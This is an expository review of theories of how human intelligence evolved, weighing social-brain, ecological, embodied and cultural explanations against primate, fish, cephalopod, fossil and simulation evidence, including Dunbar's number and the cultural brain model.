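A good memory for past fights would help an animal predict what a companion will do next, but prediction may also require mentalising, which means working out what another individual wants, knows or intends. An animal that can do this could distinguish a rival that saw where food was hidden from one that did not. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar treats mentalising and self-control as the link between brain size and group size. He cites about 20 brain-imaging studies in which certain brain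 regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, were larger in people with larger social networks.

These studies do not show that the regions evolved for social life, because experience can also change a brain. Sallet and colleagues (2011) found that macaques that laboratory staff had placed in larger groups had more grey matter in parts of the temporal and prefrontal cortex. Having many friends could likewise cause some of the association in people.

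### Dunbar's equation and Dunbar's number

In 1992 Dunbar tested the social explanation against ecological ones using data on 36 primate genera (groups of closely related species). He calculated each genus's neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups. The ratio was unrelated to the share of fruit in the diet or the size of the animals' range. He reported in *Neocortex size and group size in primates* that the relationship also held for species outside the original analysis.

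The equation that best fitted the data was

log<sub>10</sub>(*N*) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log<sub>10</sub>(*C*)

where *N* is the average group size and *C* is the neocortex ratio. A human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres and the rest of the brain about 245, so *C* is 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying this by 3.389 gives 2.077, and adding 0.093 gives 2.170. Raising 10 to the power of 2.170 gives about 148, which people usually round to 150 and call Dunbar's number.

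Doubling the neocortex ratio *C* multiplies the predicted group size by 2<sup>3.389</sup>, or about 10.5. The human ratio is about 50% higher than any other primate's, so Dunbar had to extrapolate well beyond his data. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. When he replaced the neocortex ratio with other measures of relative or absolute brain size, the prediction ranged from 108 to 249.

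Dunbar then looked for human groups of about this size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. These people typically lived in camps of 30 to 50 and belonged to tribes of 500 to 2,500. Villages and clans fell between the two, averaging 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each society has several levels of grouping and he was looking for any that matched. Later researchers estimated the size of personal networks from Christmas card lists, phone records and wedding invitations. The averages collected in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* range from 78 to 250, with a mean of 154.

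Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the prediction with newer data and methods that allow for shared ancestry, using both Bayesian models and generalised least squares, a form of regression. Their estimates varied with the method, and the intervals were so wide that they considered it futile to name a single number.

| Analysis | Predicted human group size | 95% interval |
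|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, neocortex ratio | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex ratio, Bayesian | 109 | 5–520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex ratio, least squares | 42 | 5–336 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex and rest of brain entered separately, Bayesian | 69 | 4–292 |

Dunbar replies that critics should fit the line to apes alone, because apes have larger brains than monkeys that live in groups of the same size. This would change the estimate considerably, but there are too few living ape species to estimate such a line precisely. The original figure of 148 also came from a single line through all 36 genera, including lemurs and their relatives.

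The anthropologists Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number*, also doubted that the neocortex sets the size of human groups at all. Lindenfors and colleagues quote their point that people develop customs and institutions to make up for the limits of their brains. But the social brain hypothesis does not depend on Dunbar's number, because neocortex size and group size can be correlated across species even if the correlation is too loose to predict the group size of one species.

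### Diet or company

In 2017 two larger studies cast doubt on the correlation itself, as neither found good support for an effect of group size. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared 144 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but sociality did not. Powell, Isler and Barton analysed 99 species and found that brain size was related to diet, home range size and whether the animals were active by day or night.

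Dunbar mainly objects that these studies treat a constraint as a cause. They used multiple regression, which estimates how well diet and group size each predict brain size when the other is held constant. Diet will predict brain size well in such an analysis if animals cannot run a large brain on poor food. But a rich diet may only make a large brain possible. If so, something else must have made it worth having, and Dunbar thinks this was group life.

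He recommends path analysis, which arranges the variables in a sequence and tests how well different sequences fit the data. He reports that all four published path analyses support a sequence in which larger groups select for larger brains, and larger brains then require a better diet. But correlations alone often cannot establish the direction of causation. If group size and diet are related only through brain size, a chain from group size to diet fits exactly as well as a chain from diet to group size. To choose between them, researchers need other evidence, such as which change came first. Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational.

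Dunbar also replies that primates fall into separate "grades", each with its own line relating brain size to group size, and that a single line through all of them hides the relationship. Suppose that species in one grade with neocortex ratios of 1 and 2 live in groups of 10 and 20, and that species in another grade with ratios of 3 and 4 do too. Within each grade, raising the ratio by one adds ten animals to the group, but a single line fitted to all four species shows an increase of only two.

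This can happen, but meaningless grades are easy to find. In his 2026 analysis of how brain size changes relative to body size, Dunbar measured how far each pair of related species lay from a fitted line and used a program to cluster pairs with similar distances. Points sorted this way tend to lie close to parallel lines whether or not the clusters have any biological basis. The better fit is therefore weak evidence for the grades unless something independent, such as the animals' social behaviour, also separates them.

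How researchers measure brain size explains part of the disagreement. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, whereas diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. A team that corrects brain size for body size is therefore more likely to find an effect of diet. Results also depend on which other variables a team includes. In one set of analyses in *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) found that this choice determined whether the number of males in a group was a significant predictor (*p* = 0.039 or 0.780). The number of females was significant in every combination of variables reported in that set, while the share of fruit in the diet was never significant.

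Dunbar says that brain size predicts group size in all but five of more than 50 published analyses. This count overstates the evidence because most of these studies reused the same brain measurements, as Lindenfors and colleagues point out.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to reconcile some of the results. Its model of 128 species allowed for the time brains take to adapt after a species changes its diet or social life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Brains tended to become larger when species went from living mostly apart to living in groups where several males and several females mate. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which seems to have come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.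 The kind of society may therefore matter more for brain size than the number of animals in it.

Their findings on diet partly support Dunbar. Leaf-eaters seem to have evolved smaller brains, more than fruit-eaters evolved larger ones. Diet may have constrained brain size in leaf-eaters because a gut that can digest leaves uses energy that would otherwise be available to the brain. The researchers also consider the alternative that fruit-eaters kept large brains because they needed them to find food.

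The argument continued in 2025 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes articles together with commentaries by other researchers. Dunbar's article was about how primates keep their groups together. In his response to the commentaries, *Unpacking social complexity*, he attributed several of the criticisms to major misunderstandings, mostly of the social brain hypothesis.

### Mole-rats, fish and octopuses

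If group life generally selects for large brains, the effect should also appear outside primates. The results from other animals are mixed. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more social animals generally did better on measures of cognition. But in other studies they describe, carnivores showed no link between sociality and brain size, and solitary reptiles had larger brains than social ones.

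African mole-rats are useful for testing whether social life enlarges the brain because their species differ greatly in social life but little in other ways. They all live underground and eat the buried parts of plants. Some species are solitary and aggressive, while others live in large, stable families in which usually a single pair breeds and the rest help. Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in the brains of 11 species with the isotropic fractionator, the method used for modern counts of neurons in the human brain. Solitary species had more neurons in the cortex than social ones, and the number fell as group size rose. Solitary mole-rats also have larger bodies, which may account for their extra neurons, and their brains were no larger relative to body size than those of social species. But the study found no evidence that social life had enlarged the brain.

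This is a problem especially for the bonding version, since social mole-rats recognise individuals and keep lifelong relationships. The Machiavellian version could still be right, because a helper that outwits its close relatives mostly makes its own genes less likely to survive. Kverková and colleagues conclude that living in groups does not select strongly for large brains unless animals can gain by manipulating one another. Dunbar could answer that rodents do not form primate-like bonds, but he would have to explain what those bonds require that lifelong family ties do not.

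*Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compared two wild populations of a small cichlid species that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie close together, and each fish had about six neighbours within half a metre. At the other, 14 kilometres away, shells are scarce and most fish lived in pairs. The researchers filmed 17 fish and measured the brains of 43 others. Fish at the crowded site interacted about seven times as often but fed at a similar rate. At average body size, their brains were about 17% larger.

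The comparison avoids many of the differences between species, but it includes only one site of each kind, so predators or some other local condition could be responsible. Fish brains also change readily with experience, so the difference might have developed within the animals' lifetimes. The result also fits the bonding version less well than it first appears, because the fish with larger brains had many neighbours but no stable groups, while those with smaller brains mostly lived with a long-term partner.

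Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, but many live alone, eat their own kind and die after breeding once. Basava and colleagues searched 3,933 papers on these animals and compared the 79 species with known brain sizes. Species that live on or near the seabed, which is generally richer in food and more varied than open water, had larger brains. This link was about two-thirds as strong as the link between brain size and body size. Species that gather in groups had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, though the data are also compatible with no difference.

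"Gregarious" is a crude category because it covers groups as different as a school of squid and a troop of baboons, and the study cannot test whether social bonds lead to larger brains. It does show that a large brain can evolve without a complex social life. Basava and colleagues suggest that an animal that learns by trial and error can also support a larger brain if what it learns brings in enough food. Anyone who thinks that sapience requires social life therefore needs a reason specific to sapience, not just one about large brains.

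### From social primates to human beings

A firm link between group size and brain size across primates would still leave much of human sapience unexplained, because baboons and macaques have lived in bonded groups for millions of years without developing language or advanced technology. If group life was the cause of sapience in humans, something must have made its effect much stronger than in other primates.

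Dunbar proposed in a 2026 paper that this was a change of habitat. From about 2.5 million years ago, early members of the human genus moved into more open country with more predators. Their brains began to grow much faster than their bodies, and from about 2 million years ago meat helped supply the energy. The timing fits, but baboons also live in open country and have not evolved such large brains. Fossils do not show how many companions an individual had, so researchers estimate the size of ancient groups from brain size. Those estimates assume that the hypothesis is true, so they cannot be used to test it.

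Humphrey's competition between ever cleverer rivals would explain how a modest advantage could grow into a large one. It does not explain why only one lineage went so far, and the long periods in which human ancestors' brains hardly grew are hard to reconcile with a process that should reinforce itself. Both the Machiavellian and bonding versions must also account for abilities that have little to do with companions. An animal under pressure to follow alliances might evolve a better memory for faces or quarrels and still be unable to make a stone tool. The hypothesis is most plausible if social demands led to an increase in some general capacity, such as the amount of information an animal could hold in mind, that was also useful for other purposes.

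Language may also connect group life to sapience. Dunbar argued in 1993 that people in groups of about 150 could not maintain their relationships by grooming, because it would take up too much of the day. Talking is more efficient, since one person can talk to several others at once and hear about people who are not there. In the conversations he analysed, people spent about 60% of the time on relationships and personal experiences. If he is right, large groups mattered to sapience mainly because they made language worth having. But the need to keep up friendships does not explain why people can also use language to discuss tools, numbers and plans.

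## Solving physical problems with a body

Some researchers look for the origin of sapience in physical problems, such as climbing, finding food and making tools, rather than in social life. To make a stone tool, for example, a person has to choose a suitable rock, plan where to hit it and control each blow.

The ecological intelligence hypothesis is that natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals find, extract and process food. A separate claim is that abstract thought reuses brain circuits that evolved for planning movements and making tools. Some philosophers and roboticists go further and argue that all thought depends on having a body, in which case a machine would need one too.

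Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A monkey that remembers where the fruit trees are might eat better without making anything. Even if human thought developed from toolmaking, a different kind of mind could have another origin.

### Finding and extracting food

In the late 1970s, the anthropologists Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson drew attention to extractive foraging, getting at food that is hidden or enclosed, such as nuts, termites and buried roots. An animal that eats leaves can see its food, but one that cracks nuts has to carry out several steps before it can eat. An animal that extracts the same food all year can rely on a specialised body part, like the long thin finger that aye-ayes use to pull grubs out of wood. Parker and Gibson thought intelligence would be most useful to animals that extract many kinds of food at different times of year, as capuchins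 and great apes do.

Rosati's *Foraging Cognition* (2017) tests the broader ecological hypothesis by comparing the abilities of closely related species. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar societies, but chimpanzees rely more on scattered fruit and hunt more often. They also use tools to get food, which nobody has seen wild bonobos do. In one experiment, apes watched someone hide food in ten places in a large outdoor enclosure, and the chimpanzees later remembered the places more accurately than the bonobos. In another, the apes could have one piece of food immediately or three pieces after a minute or two, and the chimpanzees were more willing to wait.

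Marmosets and tamarins show how specific these differences can be. Marmosets gouge holes in trees and wait for the sap to flow, while tamarins travel further to find insects and fruit. In experiments, marmosets are better at waiting for a larger reward, but tamarins are more willing to travel for one.

Larger comparisons also favour ecological explanations over social ones. In a study of 23 primate species, animals had to resist reaching straight for food visible inside a transparent cylinder and go in through the side instead. Species that ate a wider range of foods did better, whereas group size made no difference. Rosati suggests, however, that food and social life shaped different abilities. Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in large groups with a strict hierarchy, have only middling spatial memories but are unusually good at following another's gaze and working out rank.

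If she is right, the ecological hypothesis has much the same difficulty as the social one. It can explain why a species is good at a particular task, but sapience is useful for almost any task. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, is an example of a species with such a specific skill. Some of its clients live nearby and will wait their turn, while others leave if the wrasse doesn't attend to them at once. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* describes a test with two plates of identical food, one of which was available only briefly. An animal got the most food by eating from the temporary plate first. Adult wrasse did better than the three primates, evidently because the task resembles the problem wrasse face every day.

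Human foraging is unusual enough that it might have had broader effects. Rosati points out that hunter-gatherers eat more meat, nuts, honey and tubers than other apes do, travel further to get them, and carry food back to a camp. She therefore predicts that people have better spatial memory, more patience and self-control, and more tolerance of risk than other apes. The last prediction looks doubtful because people usually avoid risks in experiments. But most of those experiments used money, and few have compared people with other apes when food is at stake.

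Foraging is also hard to separate from social life. People learn most of their foraging techniques from others and share what they bring home. Even among ravens, a bird that finds food has to keep it from thieves. *Decision time modulates social foraging success in wild common ravens* reports that success at this depended partly on how long a bird took to decide, and describes the result as compatible with both hypotheses.

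Fossils offer another way to test whether scarce or unpredictable food selected for intelligence. If it did, human relatives in harsher or more changeable places might have had larger brains. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) matched 166 estimates of brain size from the past million years to simulations of the climate where and when each individual lived. Brains tended to be larger where rainfall had been stable over thousands of years, the opposite of what one would expect if unpredictable conditions favoured intelligence. But this effect accounted for only about 5% of the variation in brain size, while differences between *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and earlier humans accounted for 47%.

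Among the earlier humans, brains were larger in places where fewer plants grew. The researchers suggest that these places were often open grassland with many large animals, and that hunting them favored intelligence. This explanation would fit the ecological hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The study measured climate, not diet, and most of the growth from ape-sized brains happened before the period it covers. It weakens the simple idea that difficult environments made people clever, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of particular ways of getting food.

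### Thumbs and brains

If handling objects requires extra brain tissue, primates with more capable hands should have larger brains. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) tested this in 95 living and extinct species in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*. A long thumb makes it easier to grip small objects against the fingers, so they compared the bone at the base of the thumb with the matching bone of the index finger. They then checked whether species with relatively long thumbs also had larger brains, allowing for shared ancestry.

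Species with larger brains had longer thumb bones relative to their index fingers, and the relationship held when the researchers left out humans and their extinct relatives. The slope was between 0.11 and 0.13 on a logarithmic scale. If two species have index fingers of equal length and one has twice the brain mass, the larger-brained species should have a thumb bone about 2<sup>0.12</sup> times as long, or roughly 9% longer.

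Five of the six hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives) in the sample, including modern humans, had longer thumbs for their finger length than expected from other primates. Once the researchers accounted for brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba*, a small-brained species from southern Africa, still had an unusually long thumb. *Homo naledi* fitted the general trend despite its small brain.

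The study supports a link between brain size and dexterity, but not between brain size and tool use. The 28 living species observed using tools did not have longer thumbs than the others, and the relationship between thumb length and brain size did not differ between the two groups. Picking fruit or peeling stems may have mattered as much as toolmaking. Baker and colleagues do not treat brain size as a measure of general intelligence, and say only that fine control of the hands seems to require more neural processing.

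The proportions of the human hand may be much older than the large human brain. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that these proportions have changed little since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, while chimpanzees' fingers have grown longer. A hand suited to precise work may have made advanced toolmaking possible, but something else must explain why brains tripled in size much later.

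### The cerebellum

Robert Barton, a Durham University anthropologist and co-author of the thumb study, has argued for years that researchers pay too much attention to the neocortex. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the cerebellum* (2012), he points out that the neocortex takes up a high share of the brain in large mammals generally, including 71% in camels. In a large brain, the neocortex needs a lot of space for the fibres that connect its distant parts, so its volume can grow faster than its number of neurons. This is a problem for Dunbar's neocortex ratio, which may partly measure wiring and body size.

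The cerebellum takes up much less space than the cortex but holds most of the brain's neurons. When a person reaches for a cup, the cerebellum predicts what the eyes and arm should sense as the hand moves, compares this with the signals that arrive, and helps correct any difference. Its circuits look much the same throughout, yet they form loops with all the major regions of the cortex, including areas little involved in movement. Barton infers that it performs similar calculations for all of them. If it can run a prediction without any movement, it could help someone plan a series of actions, follow what another person is doing, or perhaps process the order of words in a sentence.

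Evidence from patients and brain scans gives this idea some support. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* reports that most of the human cerebellum is probably not involved in movement and that it is active during most mental tasks. Damage to the cerebellum can impair thinking, though often more subtly than it impairs movement. This suggests that the cerebellum is more likely to improve thought than to produce it.

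Barton and Venditti, in *Rapid evolution of the cerebellum in humans and other great apes* (2014), estimated how quickly different parts of the brain grew along each branch of the primate family tree. The cerebellum and neocortex usually grew together, but relative to the neocortex, the cerebellum grew about three times as fast in great apes as in other primates. The human cerebellum is 31% larger than it would be if it had followed the pattern in monkeys. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to 16 billion extra neurons, as many as the whole human cortex has. They suggest that the faster growth began when large-bodied apes had to plan safe routes while hanging beneath branches, and continued because of extractive foraging and tool use.

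Later studies disagree about how unusual ape cerebella are. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* (Magielse, Toro and colleagues, 2023) found no difference between apes and other primates in how the cerebellum scales with the rest of the brain. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* found relatively large cerebella in apes, but it also found that baboons, macaques and their close relatives have cerebella about 15% smaller than expected. Apes may therefore look exceptional partly because researchers compare them with these monkeys.

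Magielse and colleagues found a clearer change within the cerebellum. One region, connected mainly to parts of the cortex involved in language, planning and social thought, grew faster than the rest. When the rest of the cerebellum doubles in size, this region becomes about two and a half times as large (a scaling exponent of about 1.3). The pattern seems to apply to primates in general, although the measurements came from only 13 species. The pattern suggests that the cerebellum became more involved in thought as brains grew, but it doesn't show that the change was connected to tools.

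One result of the thumb study also counts against Barton's theory. In the 49 species with suitable measurements, thumb length was related to the size of the neocortex but not the cerebellum, although Baker and colleagues had expected it to be related to both. Elephants show that an enormous cerebellum is not enough for sapience.

### The brains of stone toolmakers

The archaeologist Dietrich Stout has studied toolmaking more directly, by scanning the brains of people who make stone tools. The earliest common kind, Oldowan, is mostly sharp flakes struck from a stone. Later, Acheulean toolmakers shaped stones into handaxes, which involves removing small flakes to prepare the surface for larger ones. The maker must keep the overall shape in mind while working on one part.

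Toolmakers can't swing a hammerstone inside a brain scanner, so Stout and his colleagues gave them a radioactive form of sugar that collects in active brain tissue, let them work, and scanned them afterwards. In a 2008 study of experts, handaxe-making produced more activity than flake-making in part of the right frontal lobe. This area is the counterpart of Broca's area, a region on the left that is important for language. The researchers took this as evidence that toolmaking and language use overlapping circuits, which could have evolved together.

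In 2015 Hecht, Stout and colleagues reported that brain scans of a small group of volunteers showed changes in the fibres connecting frontal and parietal areas as they learned to make stone tools over two years. The changes were larger in people who practised more, and partly reversed when people practised less. The same areas are active during toolmaking, so natural selection could have favoured people who found the skill easier to learn.

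These experiments show which parts of a modern brain toolmaking uses, but not why those parts evolved. Juggling practice also changes the brain, so such changes don't show that the brain evolved for the skill being practiced. Some of the overlap with language might also come from how people were taught. In 2017, Putt and colleagues taught some people to make stone tools with spoken instruction and others without it, and found activity in the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area only in those who had learned with speech.

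François Osiurak, a French psychologist, argues that the important ability is reasoning about objects rather than controlling movements. In his theory, people use tools by working out how physical properties such as hardness, weight and leverage will interact, which he calls "technical reasoning". An older view was that the brain stores a suitable movement for each familiar tool. Osiurak points to people with damage to the left side of the brain who can no longer use everyday tools properly. Many also struggle with unfamiliar mechanical puzzles, such as bending a wire into a hook to get something out of a box. Nobody would have a stored movement for an unfamiliar puzzle, so the difficulty seems to lie in the reasoning.

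The theory fits the moved-trap experiments, which most chimpanzees but few preschool children failed. It also suggests how physical skill could lead to more general thought, since the same understanding of leverage applies to many tools. But it mainly explains how technical thinking works. It does not explain why humans alone developed so much of it or how such thinking would lead to grammar. People can also sometimes improve a device without understanding why it works.

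### Small-brained tool users and unchanging tools

Large brains and tool use often don't occur together, though we would expect them to if making and using tools had produced human intelligence. New Caledonian crows, whose brains weigh less than 10 grams, make hooked tools and can select a tool they will need later. Octopuses also use tools, though most of their neurons are in their arms. *Homo floresiensis*, whose brain was the size of an ape's, made stone tools.

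Tool use is also rare among primates. The only nonhuman primates Rosati lists as using tools to get food in the wild are chimpanzees, orangutans, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. Gorillas have larger brains than capuchins but depend on leaves, stems and roots that they can gather by hand. So a large brain does not require tools, which are needed only for certain foods. A defender of the toolmaking account could reply that human tools are different because people combine many steps and use one tool to make another. That seems right, but then the explanation depends on what made human toolmaking special, and learning from other people is an obvious candidate.

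The archaeological record raises a problem of timing, because the most common surviving tools changed little during much of the period when human brains were growing rapidly. People began making handaxes about 1.75 million years ago and were still making them more than a million years later. Will and colleagues describe particularly rapid brain growth between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago, but faster cultural change only from about 300,000 years ago.

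This has several possible explanations. Later handaxes are often thinner and more symmetrical, which takes considerable skill. Wood, hide and plant fibre usually rot, so archaeologists may be missing the most important inventions. Larger brains could also have helped people hunt or find food in ways that left no trace in their tools. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they make the toolmaking account hard to test, because surviving tools are no longer strong evidence for or against it.

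### Whether thought needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an influential argument for embodiment in the late 1980s and early 1990s. At the time, AI researchers mostly wrote symbolic reasoning programs and tested them on tasks such as algebra and simplified puzzles. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), recount his objection that people had already done most of the intelligent work by deciding which details of the world the program could ignore. Brooks also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings than to get from those animals to human reasoning, and he concluded that moving and sensing were the harder part.

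Brooks built robots to demonstrate the alternative. One of them, the six-legged Genghis, walked over rough ground using simple rules that linked its sensors to its legs, without a map or a central plan. The Swiss roboticist Rolf Pfeifer emphasised the body itself. One of his favourite examples was a walking machine with no motor or computer. Its shape and weight are enough to carry it down a gentle slope in a natural-looking stride, so a controller for such a body would have much less to do.

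These machines show that a good body can reduce the calculation a task requires, but not that a mind without a body is impossible. Walking also favours the argument because the problem is itself about a body, which helps much less with a task like proving a theorem.

Barton and Barrett offer evidence that bears more directly on thought. In a well-known test, an infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches someone hide it in another. Young infants often still reach for the first place, which psychologists have taken to mean that they do not yet understand that objects stay where someone puts them. But a baby who fails can pass if a researcher attaches weights to its arms at a certain stage, or moves it from sitting to standing. Barton and Barrett argue that this should not happen if the test measures a concept stored in the brain. Another explanation is that the baby might know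 where the toy is but have a habit of reaching for the first place, which a change of posture or weight could break.

The claim would be weakened if people who had never been able to move much could still think normally. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and many children with it never walk. In 2002 von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease and found average intelligence scores at least as high as those of their healthy siblings. Some studies of the most severe form have found cognitive difficulties, but those children often need help to breathe and are hard to test. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that people born with missing or very short arms recognised and predicted other people's hand movements as well as anyone else, though they had never made those movements themselves.

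This evidence counts strongly against the view that each person must build up thought by walking and handling objects. It counts less against weaker versions of that view, because all these people had senses, could affect the world by looking or speaking, and had other people to bring objects to them. They also inherited brains from ancestors who had climbed, foraged and made tools. A person with no senses and no means of acting would be a better test, but no one could find out what such a person was thinking.

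Different versions of the claim would restrict someone building a machine to different degrees. If thought requires a lifetime of physical action, the builder must supply a capable body, but the evidence from people with limited movement makes this version unlikely. If thought requires only some source of information and some way to act on it, a computer with a camera might qualify, or perhaps even a language model that exchanges text with people. If bodies mattered because they shaped the brain over millions of years, the builder would need whatever those years produced, but might be able to get it another way.

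## Culture and language

People know how to bake bread, make a bow or treat a fever mostly because someone showed them. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, human intelligence comes mainly from learning from others and from the knowledge that groups accumulate. On this view, natural selection would have favoured brains that absorbed this knowledge well, and a child would need access to it to become fully sapient.

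People are less inventive on their own than they seem. Laland and Seed report that until the age of eight or nine, children do no better than other skilled tool users when they have to bend a wire to make a hook, a problem a crow has solved. Yet two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching someone else.

### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Suppose a forager discovers that soaking a bitter root makes it safe to eat. The discovery is lost when she dies unless others copy her. If they copy her reliably, the next generation grows up soaking roots, and someone may find that pounding them first works better. After enough improvements, the method is too complicated for anyone to invent in a lifetime. People who learn it easily eat better and raise more children, so natural selection favours better learners, including those whose larger brains can store more. Their descendants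 can master and improve more techniques, so the following generation has even more to learn.

The process depends on accurate copying. In one experiment that Laland and Seed describe, children who watched someone tap a box before raking out a reward copied the useless tap, while chimpanzees left it out. Copying everything is a good policy when nobody can see how a technique works. A cook preparing a poisonous root, for example, may leave the poison in by skipping a step that seems pointless. People also teach much more than other animals do. In the experiment where children, chimpanzees and capuchins tried to open a three-stage puzzle box, getting further was strongly linked to imitation, teaching and spoken instruction.

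*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that almost any skill could drive this process if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and helps people reproduce. Toolmaking, hunting and politics would all qualify. The hypothesis can therefore incorporate most of its rivals, which makes it harder to test, because evidence that foraging or alliances mattered does not count against it.

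### The cultural brain model

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, used a computer simulation to find out when such a feedback loop would start. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations. Each individual inherits a brain size (*b*), a tendency to learn from others instead of alone, a tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults. It then acquires an amount of useful knowledge (*a*) that cannot exceed its brain size.

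Large brains are costly, and knowledge offsets part of the cost. An individual's chance of dying before it can reproduce is

(*b*<sup>2</sup> / 10,000) × *e*<sup>−λ*a*/*b*</sup>

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. With a brain of size 50 and no knowledge, the chance of dying is 25%. If λ is 1 and the brain is full, the chance falls to about 9%. A full brain of size 25 would carry a risk of only about 2%, so a larger brain must also pay in some other way. In the simulation, individuals with more knowledge tend to have more offspring, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.

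An individual that learns alone fills, on average, a fixed share of its brain, while one that copies acquires a fixed share of what the other individual knows. Suppose a lone learner with a brain of size 50 acquires 25 units of knowledge on average, and copying preserves 90% of the original. Copying an average parent then yields 22.5 units, less than learning alone. But copying a lucky neighbour who has 35 units yields 31.5. Knowledge can therefore grow when individuals copy accurately and choose well whom to copy.

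Muthukrishna and colleagues counted culture as cumulative when an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge without learning from others. Culture met this standard only under a narrow set of conditions.

| Parameter | Meaning | Conditions that favoured cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Accuracy of copying | Above about 0.85 if the population started with social learners, and close to 1 if it started with lone learners |
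| ζ | Effectiveness of learning alone | High enough to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so high that copying is pointless |
| λ | Effect of knowledge on survival | High |
| φ | Effect of an individual's knowledge on its share of the group's offspring | Slight, at about 0.01 |

The first condition helps explain why cumulative culture is rare. Copying is not worthwhile when nobody knows much, so lone learners must first build up knowledge. The last condition matters because when a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, selection quickly produced large-brained animals that learned alone. These populations lost the variation they needed to switch to copying, and often died out.

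The simulation also offers another explanation for Dunbar's link between brain size and group size. Among simulated species that learned mainly from others, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, although no individual had relationships to track. Larger groups contained more knowledge to copy, and knowledge supported larger groups. Among species that learned mainly alone, the correlation was 0.42. But some correlation was almost bound to appear, because the researchers had assumed that knowledge allows a group to grow.

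Other results fit living animals less well. Primates with larger brains have longer childhoods, with a correlation of 0.61 in one study. In the simulation, brain size and the period of extended learning correlated at only 0.17 among species that relied mainly on social learning. The correlation disappeared among species that relied on it moderately, the category in which Muthukrishna and colleagues place chimpanzees and capuchins. They caution that their measure of extended learning corresponds more closely to adolescence than to childhood as a whole.

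A simulation can show that a feedback loop would work, but not that it happened. The cultural account, too, has trouble explaining why handaxes changed little for so long. If knowledge grew along with brains, the tools should have changed as well, unless most of that knowledge left no trace in stone.

### Children and apes on the same tests

If human brains evolved for learning from others, young children should be ahead of apes in social skills before they have had time to learn much else. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this prediction with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes their battery of 16 tasks, divided into a physical and a social scale. Children and apes did similarly well on the physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes. On the social tasks, which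 involved copying, communicating and reading intentions, the children were right about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third of the time.

According to Pika and colleagues, Herrmann's team concluded that the results did not support the view that people are simply more intelligent in general. A general advantage should have put the children ahead on both scales.

In 2008 Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and other primatologists objected to the testing conditions. The children sat with a parent and interacted with an adult of their own species, while the apes interacted with a human on the other side of a barrier. This difference could matter much more in reading a person's gesture than in finding food under a cup, so it might have produced some of the gap on the social scale.

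The equal scores on the physical scale may also mean less than they seem to. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, who did about as well as apes. A chimpanzee has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a baboon. If the tasks cannot detect any advantage from those extra neurons, they could also miss a difference in general capacity between a chimpanzee and a child. The chimpanzees compared with the children were also about ten years old on average, so they were near adulthood, while the children had most of their development ahead of them.

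The hypothesis predicts that a species with more opportunities to learn from others will, over many generations, also become better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, with Bornean ones in zoos, where both live in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better, explored more cautiously and were better at holding back impulsive responses. This supports the prediction, although other differences between the two species could explain the results.

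### Shared intentionality

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist and one of Herrmann's co-authors, proposes more specifically that the children had shared intentionality and the apes lacked it. Shared intentionality is the ability and motivation to take part in a joint activity with shared goals and attention. For example, two people carrying a table adjust to each other because both want to get the table through the door.

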